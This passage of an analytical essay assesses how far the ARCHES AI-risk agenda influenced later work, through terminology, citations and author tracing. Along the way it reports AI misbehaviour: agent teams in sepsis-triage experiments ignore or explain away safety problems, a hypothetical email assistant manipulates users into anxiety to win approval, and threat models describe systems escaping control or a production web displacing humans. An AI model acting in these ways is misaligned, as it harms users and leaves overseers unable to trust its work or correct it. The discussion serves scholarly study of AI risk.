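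The chapter's subtitle, "A History of AI Existential Safety", might still reflect the influence of ARCHES. On the podcast, Critch complains that people had been saying "AI safety" when they meant preventing human extinction, and had ended up claiming that keeping self-driving cars on the road wasn't really AI safety. He wanted them to call the larger problem "existential safety". But that term is a fairly obvious counterpart to "existential risk", so different people could easily have arrived at it separately, and it is much weaker evidence than "prepotent" would have been.

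Other writers chose different terms, such as "uncontrollable AI" in *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk*, a forum post for politicians and for scientists in other fields. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists "loss of control" among four systemic risks that must be assessed, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Anyone writing for European regulators therefore has a good reason to use that term rather than "prepotent".

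"Loss of control" has no single settled meaning. Uuk and colleagues use it to mean that a system's developers can no longer reliably predict or steer its behaviour. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is before discussing how we might lose it. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Power over our surroundings isn't enough on this definition, since a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. People can lose control in this sense without any AI system gaining it, and through systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

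Neither definition matches prepotence. Suppose a company's scheduling software starts behaving unpredictably and the developers switch it off after a week. Under Uuk and colleagues' definition, the developers lost control for that week, although their evidence review covers only systems that seek power. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, whether the developers lost control depends on whether the software kept somebody from setting or achieving their goals. The software was never prepotent, because people could stop it and it didn't transform the Earth.

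According to Critch and Krueger, people might still have some ability to direct a prepotent system's effects even if they could no longer stop or reverse them. Developers who could still reliably predict and steer such a system would not have lost control of it in Uuk and colleagues' sense. A scorer therefore can't treat every paper on loss of control as a paper on prepotence under another name.

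The closest match is a 2025 scheme by Charlotte Stix and co-authors, which Uuk and colleagues describe. It sorts cases by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the consequences). A case that is high on both counts as "strict" loss of control. Severity and persistence resemble the two conditions for prepotence, a very large impact that nobody can stop. The resemblance alone is little evidence that the scheme drew on ARCHES, because Stix and her co-authors worked out their categories while reviewing the definitions in the literature, and anyone who thinks about disasters is likely to ask how bad they are and whether they can be undone.

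Following references from paper to paper can mislead in a similar way. Uuk and colleagues take their definition from Yampolskiy's 2020 paper on controllability, which quotes the ARCHES definition of control. They use Yampolskiy's own division of control into four types and nothing he quoted from ARCHES, but a citation map would still show a path from ARCHES to their 2026 paper. One of the four types is "delegated control", in which a system acts on its own judgement of what humans would approve of. A keyword search for "delegation" might return it, but ARCHES uses that word more broadly, even for systems that follow direct orders.

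### Who gets the credit for "enfeeblement"

"Enfeeblement" is another distinctive word in ARCHES, where it means people becoming physically or mentally weaker because of help or interference from AI systems. Critch and Krueger list it among the social conditions that make a catastrophe more likely, because weakened people and institutions might mismanage the dangerous technologies they had inherited. A scorer who searched recent papers for the word would find *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026), which credits the idea to Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) and doesn't mention ARCHES.

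Rousse's argument also fits that credit. Rousse starts from Russell's worry that people will forget how to run their own civilisation and become like passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Rousse argues that we could lose something more basic, the ability to care about things, which takes skills that we have to practise. These include being open to concerns we didn't choose and putting vague concerns into words for ourselves. If an AI system writes all of someone's messages and arguments, that person gets less practice at the second skill. This argument doesn't depend on the role of enfeeblement in ARCHES.

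Rousse describes framing influence unusually well. In Rousse's view, Russell's phrase "human enfeeblement" turned a vague unease into a concern that people could recognise. Rousse compares it with "emotional labor", the phrase the sociologist Arlie Hochschild used to draw attention to the work of managing one's feelings in a paid job. By this account, "human enfeeblement" did for Russell what Critch and Krueger might have hoped "prepotent AI" would do for them.

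Russell's book came out the year before ARCHES, and Critch worked at the research centre that Russell led. The passage on enfeeblement in ARCHES doesn't cite him, but he is a plausible source for it. If both ARCHES and Rousse drew on Russell, they would share the word without either having influenced the other. That would greatly change the numbers in the earlier example. If 10% of papers influenced by ARCHES mentioned enfeeblement, compared with 8% of similar papers it hadn't influenced, finding the word would raise the scorer's estimate only from 20% to about 24%.

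The idea that we might be unable to stop our machines is older still, and ARCHES quotes two early sources for it. In 1951, the computer scientist Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned about machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for us to interfere once we have started them. An author who writes about unstoppable AI without using the word "prepotent" could have got the idea from either of them, or from one of the many people they influenced.

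A scorer tracing enfeeblement to ARCHES would need to look for an idea found in ARCHES but not in Russell's book. One candidate is the suggestion that societies should agree on measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory, and keep tracking them so that a widespread decline would be noticed.

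## "Multi/multi", a category cited to mark what a paper leaves out

The four delegation categories are easier to reuse than prepotence, because a writer can mention them without taking a position on human extinction. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) cites ARCHES for multi/multi delegation, in which several people or groups rely on several AI systems, and then sets most problems of that kind aside.

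### The DeepMind footnote

The DeepMind team sorts risks from AI into four areas, according to what causes the harm. Misuse means a user deliberately gets a system to do harm, as when a hacker uses one to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment means the system knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend. A mistake happens when the system causes harm without knowing it will. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment wouldn't have prevented the harm.

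The team acknowledges in a footnote that many writers use "misalignment" more broadly. They give "most harms from failures of multi-multi alignment" as an example of what their narrower definition excludes, citing ARCHES, and class these harms as mainly structural. A little later, they declare structural risks "out of scope of this paper".

A citation index counts this as one more citation for ARCHES. Anyone who used that count to measure progress on multi/multi delegation would be including a paper whose authors use the category to explain what they won't study.

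The team excludes structural risks because each often needs its own approach and because an AI developer can do little about them alone, since solutions often require new norms or institutions. The team also expects much of its technical work to help indirectly. If developers learn to align a model to any target they choose, governments can regulate models even with loosely worded requirements. This seems right, but it helps most once people have agreed on what they want, and with many stakeholders, reaching agreement may be the hard part.

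Under the codebook for citation contexts, the footnote is a delegation-category citation. It is the fourth coded passage and the only one that cites ARCHES for prepotence or a delegation category. If 80% of all citing papers did so, a random sample of four would contain one or none about 3% of the time. Under the looser rule that counts "power-seeking AI" as prepotence, two of the four passages qualify, and the same 80% rate would produce two or fewer about 18% of the time. None of the four cites ARCHES for a direction, which is compatible with up to 53% of citing papers doing so. These figures all assume a random sample, but the four passages were not randomly sampled.

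The footnote is weak evidence of framing influence. The team would almost certainly have had a category for structural risks without ARCHES, since it cites a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe on how such risks arise, and Dafoe is one of the DeepMind paper's thirty authors. The team translated ARCHES's term into one it already had. It lists the gradual loss of human control as an example of a structural risk and cites later work for it, including a 2021 essay by Critch and *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger co-wrote.

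Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, ran the *Alignment Newsletter*, so the team probably knew ARCHES from more than the newsletter's summary. The paper covers interpretability and uncertainty estimation, which are close to Direction 1 (transparency and explainability) and Direction 2 (calibrated confidence reports), both part of single/single delegation. A scorer who went by the paper's subject would therefore match it to single/single, although the footnote cites multi/multi.

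### Why "structural" and "multi/multi" don't match

The word "most" in the footnote is necessary because Critch and Krueger sort cases by how many people and systems are involved, while the DeepMind team sorts them by whether anyone in particular is at fault.

Suppose a thief uses an AI agent to trick another person's agent into sending money. Two people and two systems are involved, so it is a multi/multi case, but DeepMind would class it as misuse. DeepMind's examples of structural problems include AI companions that could distract people from real relationships, even though a person with a companion is one human with one system. DeepMind also reserves "structural" for harms that build up slowly enough for people to have time to respond. If trading agents with many owners crashed a market within minutes, the failure would be multi/multi but not clearly structural.

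A scorer therefore can't count papers on structural risk as papers on multi/multi delegation. The footnote also uses "alignment" where ARCHES uses "delegation", and a hyphen instead of a slash, so a search for "multi/multi delegation" would miss it.

### "Single-single" without ARCHES

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the economics of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency to AI systems that carry out tasks for people. Principal-agent problems arise when someone acts on another person's behalf but has different goals or better information. The common law of agency sets out what someone in that role owes the person they act for.

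Kolt argues that "single-single" alignment, in which one AI agent reliably pursues one person's goals, is too narrow. An agent that runs an online shop as its owner wants might still charge some customers unfairly or buy products that badly damage the environment. A perfectly obedient agent would also be useful to criminals. He wants designers and regulators to consider interests beyond the user's.

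The first note in this part of the article cites three works on cooperative AI, two of them by Allan Dafoe and co-authors, and the notes to the argument don't mention ARCHES. ARCHES may therefore have influenced the article's framing without being cited. One of the three works, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, thanks Critch for his input, so the vocabulary could have passed from him to Dafoe's group and then to Kolt. A scorer could check by searching the three works for "single-single" and seeing whom they credit.

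Kolt could also have reached the idea through economics or law. Economists already study agents who serve several principals with different preferences, and the common law calls such principals "coprincipals". A trustee, for example, may have to treat several beneficiaries impartially. The resemblance to ARCHES is therefore mostly in the wording, and "single-single" is a much less distinctive phrase than "prepotent AI".

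Kolt asks when an AI agent should be allowed to appoint other agents, and whether those agents should report only to the agent that appointed them or also to the human user. These questions overlap with Direction 18, purpose inheritance, which concerns how one AI system's purpose carries over to others it creates. But Kolt approaches the problem as a lawyer, and he leaves open whose interests AI agents should serve when their users disagree.

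### Similar problems under other names

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on what ARCHES would call single/multi delegation, but it uses the term "multi-agent teams". The experiments tested whether a model that behaves well alone still does so in a team. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

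The two goals were incompatible. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. That alone would cost $108,000, or an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of the sepsis cases that the teams' programs caught was on average about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. On a different task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so a good result on one task may be a poor predictor of the result on another.

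The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own part of the work and were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. When they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or explain it away. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

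This is fairly close to Direction 17, hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning, which also involves dividing up tasks and delegating the parts, although these teams included no humans. The experiments build on a study from earlier in 2026 that had already found a gap between single agents and teams, so Srinivasan and colleagues had a good reason, unrelated to ARCHES, to run them.

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of multi/multi delegation. After an earthquake, AI agents representing a charity, two governments and a logistics company have to organise the delivery of medical aid. All four parties want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go to those in greatest need, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could cooperate smoothly and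 still deliver the aid unfairly.

Carichon and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how agents work together, what their users want and what is good for people as a single problem, using simulations and benchmarks. This resembles Direction 29, human-compatible equilibria, but the paper is a call for research, so it matches the direction only in subject. Its authors work at Mila, the Montreal institute that Krueger belonged to when ARCHES came out. Mila is large and five years had passed, so this shared affiliation is very little evidence of influence.

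| Paper | Terms | Treatment of problems with several people or systems |
|---|---|---|
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | "Multi-multi alignment", citing ARCHES | Leaves most of them out of scope |
| Kolt | "Single-single" alignment, citing work on cooperative AI | Argues that they matter and leaves the main questions open |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | "Multi-agent teams" | Test how teams fail and what helps |
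| Carichon and colleagues | "Multi-agent systems" | Propose a broader definition of alignment and call for benchmarks |

Of these four papers, the one with experiments on several systems doesn't use the ARCHES labels. The four were picked partly for their differences, so they can't show whether this is typical.

### Whether a category counts as progress

A classification can be a contribution even if nobody cites it for a research project. Someone who knew the earlier work on single/single delegation as "alignment" could easily have thought it covered the whole problem. Dividing the subject into four categories shows that three have had less attention. Readers of the DeepMind footnote similarly learn that most multi/multi harms would remain unaddressed even if the plan succeeded completely.

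A category can also help to raise money. In the 2000s, global health researchers began to group certain parasitic and bacterial infections as "neglected tropical diseases". The infections have different causes and treatments, but together they could compete for attention with malaria and HIV. In 2012, drug companies, governments and foundations jointly pledged to control or eliminate ten of them. The name probably helped, though cheap and donated medicines surely did too. A funder could likewise invite proposals on multi/multi delegation, and might hear from economists who study bargaining and would not answer a call for work on "alignment".

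On the other hand, naming a problem can make it easier to set aside. If every AI company declared multi/multi failures out of scope in one sentence and cited ARCHES, the citation count would rise without any progress on the problem. The category is also too broad to give a researcher much idea of where to start, since it includes both shopping agents that collude on prices and military systems that escalate a war. The twenty-nine directions were supposed to help with that. The distinction between one and many was also already familiar to economists and lawyers.

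Both sides could accept a test that compares papers that use the label with similar papers that don't. If the category has changed what people work on, the two groups should differ in subject.

### Comparing papers with and without the label

To run this test, a scorer would search the full text of AI safety papers for all variants of the label, such as "multi/multi", "multi-multi" and "single-single", and discard unrelated uses. The scorer would then match each remaining paper with about two that don't use the label. These should be from the same year, of the same type, and by authors who had already worked on similar subjects. Type matters because a roadmap is more likely than an experimental paper to discuss categories and less likely to report experiments.

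Matching the papers on their own subject would be a mistake. If the scorer compared a labelled paper on teams of agents only with other papers on teams of agents, both groups would study the same things by design, and any effect of the label would disappear.

Coders would next read each paper's methods and results, with the introduction removed and the labels blacked out, because a coder who saw "multi/multi" might score the paper too generously. They would record whether the main result concerns more than one stakeholder or more than one system, and whether it matches a direction in the chapters on single/multi, multi/single or multi/multi delegation.

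Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 of 30 labelled papers (40%) and 15 of 60 comparison papers (25%) have a main result about several stakeholders or systems. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +36 percentage points, so the label might have had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the scorer would need about 150 papers in each group, but only about 44 papers cite ARCHES for any reason. Papers like Kolt's could enlarge the labelled group, but the test would probably still detect only a large effect.

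A large difference could also arise because people who already want to study many agents are more likely to look for a vocabulary that fits. The scorer could partly address this by checking how each author's papers changed after they first used the label, and how the papers of similar authors who never used it changed over the same period. The second group is important because AI agents became much more common over these years, and many researchers would have moved towards teams of agents anyway. But an author may also have changed interests a few months before picking up the label, and publication dates wouldn't show which came first.

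Other problems would hide a real effect. Some authors in the comparison group may have picked up the idea from a talk or a colleague without using the label, which would make the two groups more alike. Papers that use the label to exclude a subject would lower the labelled group's average. The scorer should therefore analyse papers like DeepMind's separately from those that use the label to describe their own work.

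The scorer would test whether the category attracts money by comparing calls for proposals instead of papers. The useful cases would be funders who adopted the label partway through a programme, because the scorer could check whether the projects they funded afterwards would have qualified under the earlier calls.

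## What the authors of ARCHES did next

Critch and Krueger kept writing about AI risk after 2020, and some of their later work reuses ideas from ARCHES. Anyone who likes those ideas can cite the later work instead, which adds nothing to the citation count for ARCHES. A scorer can find such cases by author tracing, which means checking which of a paper's ideas its authors, their students and their co-authors carried into later work.

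### How to trace an author

The scorer first lists everything each author has published since mid-2020, including forum posts, where Critch put some of his most relevant work. For each item, the scorer notes which concept or direction from ARCHES it matches, if any, and whether it cites ARCHES. Items that match nothing should stay on the list, because keeping only Critch's work on many interacting systems would make his later work look more like a continuation of ARCHES than it was. For example, he also co-wrote *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which is about single agents.

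The scorer then does the same for students and co-authors, who may have picked up an idea in conversation. Students' work needs extra care because supervisors often suggest their topics. If one of Krueger's students worked on Direction 6, preference learning, the idea might have come from Krueger without the student reading ARCHES.

A self-citation is a citation between two papers that share at least one author, and the scorer should count these separately. The rule is a little strict when only one of a paper's six authors co-wrote ARCHES, since any of the other five may have suggested the reference. Reporting the count both with and without self-citations avoids having to guess who did.

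The scorer should also match the authors' earlier papers to the twenty-nine directions, as a baseline. The directions cover so much of AI research that many papers by any safety researcher will fit one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 of an author's 10 earlier papers match a direction, and 14 of the 20 later papers do. At the earlier rate, 12 of the later papers would have matched anyway. That leaves only two matches that might be due to ARCHES, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

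### TASRA's tree of risks

The clearest case of reuse is a taxonomy that Critch published with Stuart Russell three years after ARCHES. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the ways AI could harm a whole society by who caused the harm, whether they acted as one group, and whether they meant to do it. ARCHES has a similar scheme for the ways someone could come to deploy a misaligned prepotent AI system.

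Both schemes are decision trees. The reader starts with a disaster and answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who built the technology. Each answer either settles the type of risk or leads to the next question, so every disaster is assigned a type. Critch and Russell compare this to fault tree analysis, which engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system could fail. They also warn that a taxonomy can cover every case and still be useless, as it would be if it sorted disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month.

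| Question about the developers | Type in ARCHES | Type in TASRA |
|---|---|---|
| Was one group mainly responsible? | 1a, uncoordinated development, if not | 1, diffusion of responsibility, if not |
| Did they foresee how large the effect would be? | 1b, unrecognized prepotence, if not | 2, "bigger than expected", if not |
| Did they foresee the danger? | 1c, unrecognized misalignment, if not | 3, "worse than expected", if not |
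| Did they allow the deployment? | 1d, involuntary deployment, if not; 1e, voluntary deployment, if so | Not asked |
| Did they intend harm? | Not asked; 1e covers both answers | 4, willful indifference, if not |
| Were they acting for a state? | Not asked | 5, criminal weaponization, if not; 6, state weaponization, if so |

The first three questions in the ARCHES and TASRA trees are nearly the same and come in the same order, although the types have new names in TASRA. The trees differ more from the fourth question on. ARCHES describes three kinds of people who might deploy a deadly system on purpose: those who don't care whether humanity survives, those who want a weapon, and those confused by bad moral arguments. TASRA makes indifference a separate type and splits those who want a weapon into criminals and states, but it has no separate type for the confused.

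TASRA also has no type for involuntary deployment, which in ARCHES covers accidents, theft, and a system that gets itself released. Critch and Russell mention a lab leak as an example of an impact that is bigger than expected, but this doesn't fit developers who knew exactly what they had. Suppose a careful team recognizes that its system is dangerous and locks it away, and thieves steal it. The team expected a major impact, knew about the danger and intended no harm, so anyone who followed TASRA's questions about the creators would have to call this willful indifference. The ARCHES tree handles this case better because it counts theft as involuntary deployment.

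TASRA differs from ARCHES most in what it counts as a disaster. ARCHES classifies ways humanity could become extinct, whereas TASRA covers any harm on the scale of a society. In one of TASRA's stories, an email assistant gets more approval from users when it makes them nervous about offending people. It learns to do this more and more, until much of the population is anxious and distrustful. This harm doesn't require an unstoppable system, and ARCHES's word for such systems, "prepotent", doesn't appear in TASRA.

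Critch and Russell discuss three of the four delegation categories from ARCHES (single/single, multi/single and multi/multi) in their section on impacts that are worse than expected, but leave out single/multi. ARCHES also lists four social conditions as making a catastrophe more likely. Critch and Russell turn one of these, the economic displacement of humans, into a long story about the first type of risk. They mention another, enfeeblement, only in passing, when they say that a system might debilitate its user to make itself needed.

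Critch and Russell don't cite ARCHES for any of this, although they do cite three of Critch's own papers on shared control, which he wrote or co-wrote in 2017 and 2018. They also remark that few people have attempted an exhaustive taxonomy of these risks, and they criticise an earlier one by Roman Yampolskiy for assuming that a system's creators all have the same intention. ARCHES had already offered what it called an exhaustive tree, whose first question was whether there was a single responsible team. A scorer who looked only at papers that cite ARCHES would miss the paper most closely related to it.

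### Critch's essay on multipolar failure

The story about economic displacement came to TASRA from a forum post Critch published on 31 March 2021, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" describes a world with several powerful actors instead of one. Critch wanted to show how humanity could die out because of AI without any single person, company or machine being the cause.

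ARCHES contains an early version of the story, in which automated companies come to run an economy that no longer needs people. The 2021 version starts with software that helps managers make decisions. Companies that use it outcompete those that don't, so nearly all companies automate their management and then the rest of their work. Companies in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other and form what Critch calls a "production web". People are happy at first because goods become very cheap. By the time they realise the companies aren't working for them, they depend on the web too much to stop it, and it gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen they need.

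Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that keep up with the automated companies, and the ending stays the same. He calls a process like this a robust agent-agnostic process because it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. Critch concludes that fixing one AI system or shutting down one company might not be enough, since competition would lead others to take its place.

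Critch and Russell reuse much of this story in TASRA, often word for word, but change the companies' goals and the ending. In the 2021 version, each company's goal was roughly to maximise production. When a reader asked in the comments why any company would want that if it served its shareholders, Critch replied that boards would give their automated managers more freedom to keep up with rivals, even though every board would prefer that they all slow down. In TASRA, the companies instead have a vague mixture of goals, including profit, size and status, learned by imitating human business leaders. The ending is also less certain. People might shut the web down, at the cost of decades of economic disruption, or they might fight it or die out.

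The post cites ARCHES, but only in a list of earlier thinking on the subject. Critch gives the exact passage, Risk Type 2b, on economic displacement, so the link between the two versions is much easier to establish than the link between the two decision trees. But the list also includes a 2016 essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander described an "ascended economy", a network of companies that operates without humans and gradually stops serving them.

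The forum lists dozens of posts that link to the post, including one from as recently as March 2026. A scorer counting them would have to exclude Critch's own posts and duplicates of posts that appeared on two forums. The dates are also an unreliable guide to when interest in the production web began. The list includes Critch's post on research areas from 19 November 2020, four months before the post it links to, so he must have added the link later.

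An undated message to an Oregon State University mailing list, *AI alignment reading group*, invites people to discuss the post that Friday. It quotes Critch's conclusion about robust processes and his call for more research on them. The group may never have published anything as a result, but its members spent some time on an idea that partly came from ARCHES.

### Gradual disempowerment

Krueger returned to the subject in January 2025 with five coauthors. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future through many small steps, without any AI system planning to take over. The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy. More importantly, these systems need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and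 would fail if they treated people too badly.

If AI systems could do all of this work better, that need would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to oil-funded states, which can listen less to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Using one societal system to correct another could also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

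Kulveit and colleagues cite ARCHES in one sentence of their paper's related-work section. They write that Critch and Krueger ask what existential risks AI might bring and urge researchers to consider the "numerous potential side effects of many AI systems interacting". The first half of that sentence closely follows the ARCHES abstract, and the quotation comes from the overview in the introduction, so someone who had read only the opening pages could have written it.

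A coder would probably record the passage as an "other risk argument" and mark it as a self-citation. Like the four passages coded earlier, it doesn't cite ARCHES for a research direction. It suggests framing influence at most, because it credits ARCHES with a worthwhile question but not with any research that the paper continues. The other five authors might have learned the question from Krueger, from ARCHES or from somewhere else.

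Risk Type 2b is the part of ARCHES closest to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. In it, Critch and Krueger warn that humans would lose their influence over an automated economy once it no longer depended on trade with them. This is a short version of the argument about dependence, at least for the economy. But for an earlier account of how competition could displace people, Kulveit and colleagues quote TASRA at length and note that one of its risks matches theirs.

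Some of their proposals resemble directions in ARCHES. They want AI systems in law and science to be understandable to humans, which is close to Direction 1 (transparency and explainability). They also call for research on how people relate to large systems of many agents, which is close to Direction 29 (human-compatible equilibria). But they don't credit ARCHES for either proposal, and the paper argues for such research without reporting any.

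Critch and Krueger wanted societies to track human abilities such as literacy, whereas Kulveit and colleagues want to track human influence, for example through the share of the economy's output that comes from AI or the complexity of new laws. People could keep all their abilities and still lose their influence because nobody needed them any more. Loosely matching the two proposals could therefore easily mislead.

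### Where the credit goes

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites TASRA twice and ARCHES once. Its introduction lists TASRA among several works on large-scale risks from AI, and its related-work section quotes TASRA's account of the production web. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which neither Critch nor Krueger co-wrote, cites *Gradual Disempowerment* and a 2021 essay by Critch for the gradual loss of human control. The essay is almost certainly the one on multipolar failure. Both papers credit later works for an idea that also appears in ARCHES.

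Reviews that collect taxonomies of AI risk could widen the citation gap between TASRA and ARCHES. Someone compiling one could easily find TASRA, which has "taxonomy" in its full title, and miss the tree in ARCHES, which takes up a few pages of a long report on research directions.

Adding up the citations of ARCHES, the 2021 post and TASRA would give ARCHES too much credit, because much of TASRA, including the story about the email assistant, has no counterpart in ARCHES. A fairer method is to read each citation of the later works and count only those that cite something already in ARCHES. For *Gradual Disempowerment*, the quotation about the production web would count, but the mention in the introduction would not. The scorer should report this figure separately and count each citing paper once, since a paper may cite several of these works.

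A list of Critch's papers would miss effects outside publications. Kulveit and colleagues quote a post from October 2024 in which he put an additional 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He thought this would most likely happen through the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without humans. The post's title describes it as his motivation for working in AI health technology. If the idea affected his choice of work, that is a larger effect than most citations reflect.

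### Did ARCHES cause any of this?

Critch and Krueger may have continued to pursue interests they had before 2020. Those interests would then explain why the later papers resemble ARCHES, and they might have led Critch and Krueger to write much the same papers even without ARCHES.

The evidence for this is good in at least one case. Critch and Russell call for ways to share control of powerful AI systems, which resembles Direction 25, shareable execution control. They describe a conflict between getting people to agree to a deal and treating them fairly over time. Suppose Alice is fairly sure it will rain tomorrow and Bob is fairly sure it won't. Both might accept a system that will obey Alice if it rains and Bob if it doesn't, because each expects to be in control. But one of them will end up with no control. Critch and Russell cite their own 2017 work on this problem, so Critch was studying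 how several people could share one system three years before ARCHES named such cases "multi/single delegation".

Both documents also use the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped out a large part of the US stock market's value. According to his forum profile, Critch once worked as an algorithmic stock trader, so he would hardly have needed ARCHES to think of this example. The profile also lists open-source game theory and races between AI developers among his research interests, but it is undated, so we can't tell from it whether those interests came before ARCHES.

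On the other side, there is some testimony that ARCHES changed its authors' thinking. In his November 2020 post on research areas, Critch said he had formed his views "mostly pursuant to writing" ARCHES. This is better evidence than a resemblance between two papers, because he is describing how he came to his opinions. But he credits writing ARCHES, not publishing it, and his later work might have been the same if he and Krueger had never released the report. A funder deciding whether to pay researchers to write agendas should count this as a benefit, but it is not evidence that published agendas influence other people.

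Dated drafts could help separate the two explanations. The ARCHES preprint is dated 11 June 2020, but the authors must have had most of the ideas well before then. If notes from 2018 already contained the decision tree and the delegation categories, ARCHES mainly recorded what its authors already thought. If they first appeared in a late draft, after the authors had worked through the research directions, the writing probably helped produce them. Earlier papers can serve the same purpose when no drafts survive, as the work on shared control does.

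Newcomers would be even more informative, because a common cause in the authors' own past can't explain what other people do. Russell may be an example. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he treated humanity and its machines as if they were one person and one machine. In TASRA, he and Critch write that this view "is not enough". A reader who compared only these two works might conclude that ARCHES, which came out between them, had changed his mind.

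But Russell had already written about systems with several masters in 2017, before his own book. Critch also reports in the 2021 post that Russell told him, in conversations about the book, that society as a whole has to solve the problem of learning what people want. Russell may therefore have used the simpler picture in his book for convenience. In any case, he had worked closely with Critch for years, so he could have taken up the ideas in ARCHES without reading it.

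A more convincing newcomer would be a researcher with no ties to either author and no earlier papers on the subject, who took up a direction after 2020 and could explain how ARCHES led them to it. Krueger's five co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment* don't meet this standard, since they worked with him, but they would still be worth asking. Kulveit and colleagues describe their argument as a generalisation of earlier work on how AI affects the economy and culture separately. The two papers they name for this are by other people, one from 2018, and they also cite Alexander's 2016 essay. If the co-authors had read these before they knew of ARCHES, most of the argument would probably have existed without it.

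## Work on many humans and many systems that may owe ARCHES nothing

Many researchers have studied problems with several people or several AI systems, and their work often fits an ARCHES direction whether or not they had heard of the report. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people at once. It appeared on arXiv on 19 July 2020, fifty days after CHAI announced ARCHES. One of its four authors, Stuart Russell, led CHAI, where Critch worked.

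### One robot and several people

In an assistance game, a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does. The person has good reason to teach the robot well, because it will use what it learns to help them. Russell and others at Berkeley introduced the idea in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

Fickinger and colleagues replace the one person with several who may want different things. The robot watches all of them, estimates what each one wants, and tries to maximise a combination of their interests, such as the total. People therefore have a reason to mislead the robot about what they want.

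For example, suppose a robot sets the heating in a shared flat to the average of the temperatures that two people choose. Ana likes 20°C and Ben likes 24°C, so if both choose honestly, the robot sets it to 22°C. If Ben pretends to like 28°C, the average becomes 24°C and he gets what he wants. With N people, a person can get their target temperature by choosing N times that target minus the sum of everyone else's choices, which for Ben is 2 × 24 − 20 = 28.

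A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard shows that this problem is hard to avoid. If a collective decision rule always gives each person a best choice that doesn't depend on what the others do, it either lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes. Rules that use chance can also mix rules of these kinds. Fickinger and colleagues show that the theorem applies to their robot when people care much more about what the robot does later than about what happens while they are teaching it.

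The researchers also simulated two people guiding a robot around a small grid with three kinds of feature. The second person liked the second feature slightly more than the first and didn't care about the third. When the first person cared only about the first feature, the second person did best by being honest. When the first person cared only about the third, the researchers' program found a misleading route that served the second person better.

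Their remedy is to make people experience the effects of their lies while the robot learns. If Ben has to sit in a room at 28°C during that time, he may decide that lying isn't worth it. Five months later, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in another paper titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, with a new subtitle. In a vote among three people on three options, a third of the possible preferences gave a voter reason to vote strategically when the votes had no consequences of their own. This fell to a ninth when the votes mattered to the voters as much as the final decision did.

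Even if people are honest, a robot that sees only each person's favourite may not be able to tell which option has the highest total value. One person might value three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but it is neither person's favourite.

In ARCHES terms, all of this is multi/single delegation. The closest match is probably Direction 24, resolving planning disagreements. Direction 25, shareable execution control, is a looser match. The July abstract mentions "shared control", but there the robot decides who operates it next, partly to learn what people want.

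### Why the topic and the timing settle so little

The published version of ARCHES is very unlikely to have prompted the July paper. A workshop at ICML, a large machine learning conference held that month, had already accepted the paper, so the team would have had only a few weeks to read ARCHES, choose the topic, prove the theorems, run the experiment and submit the result.

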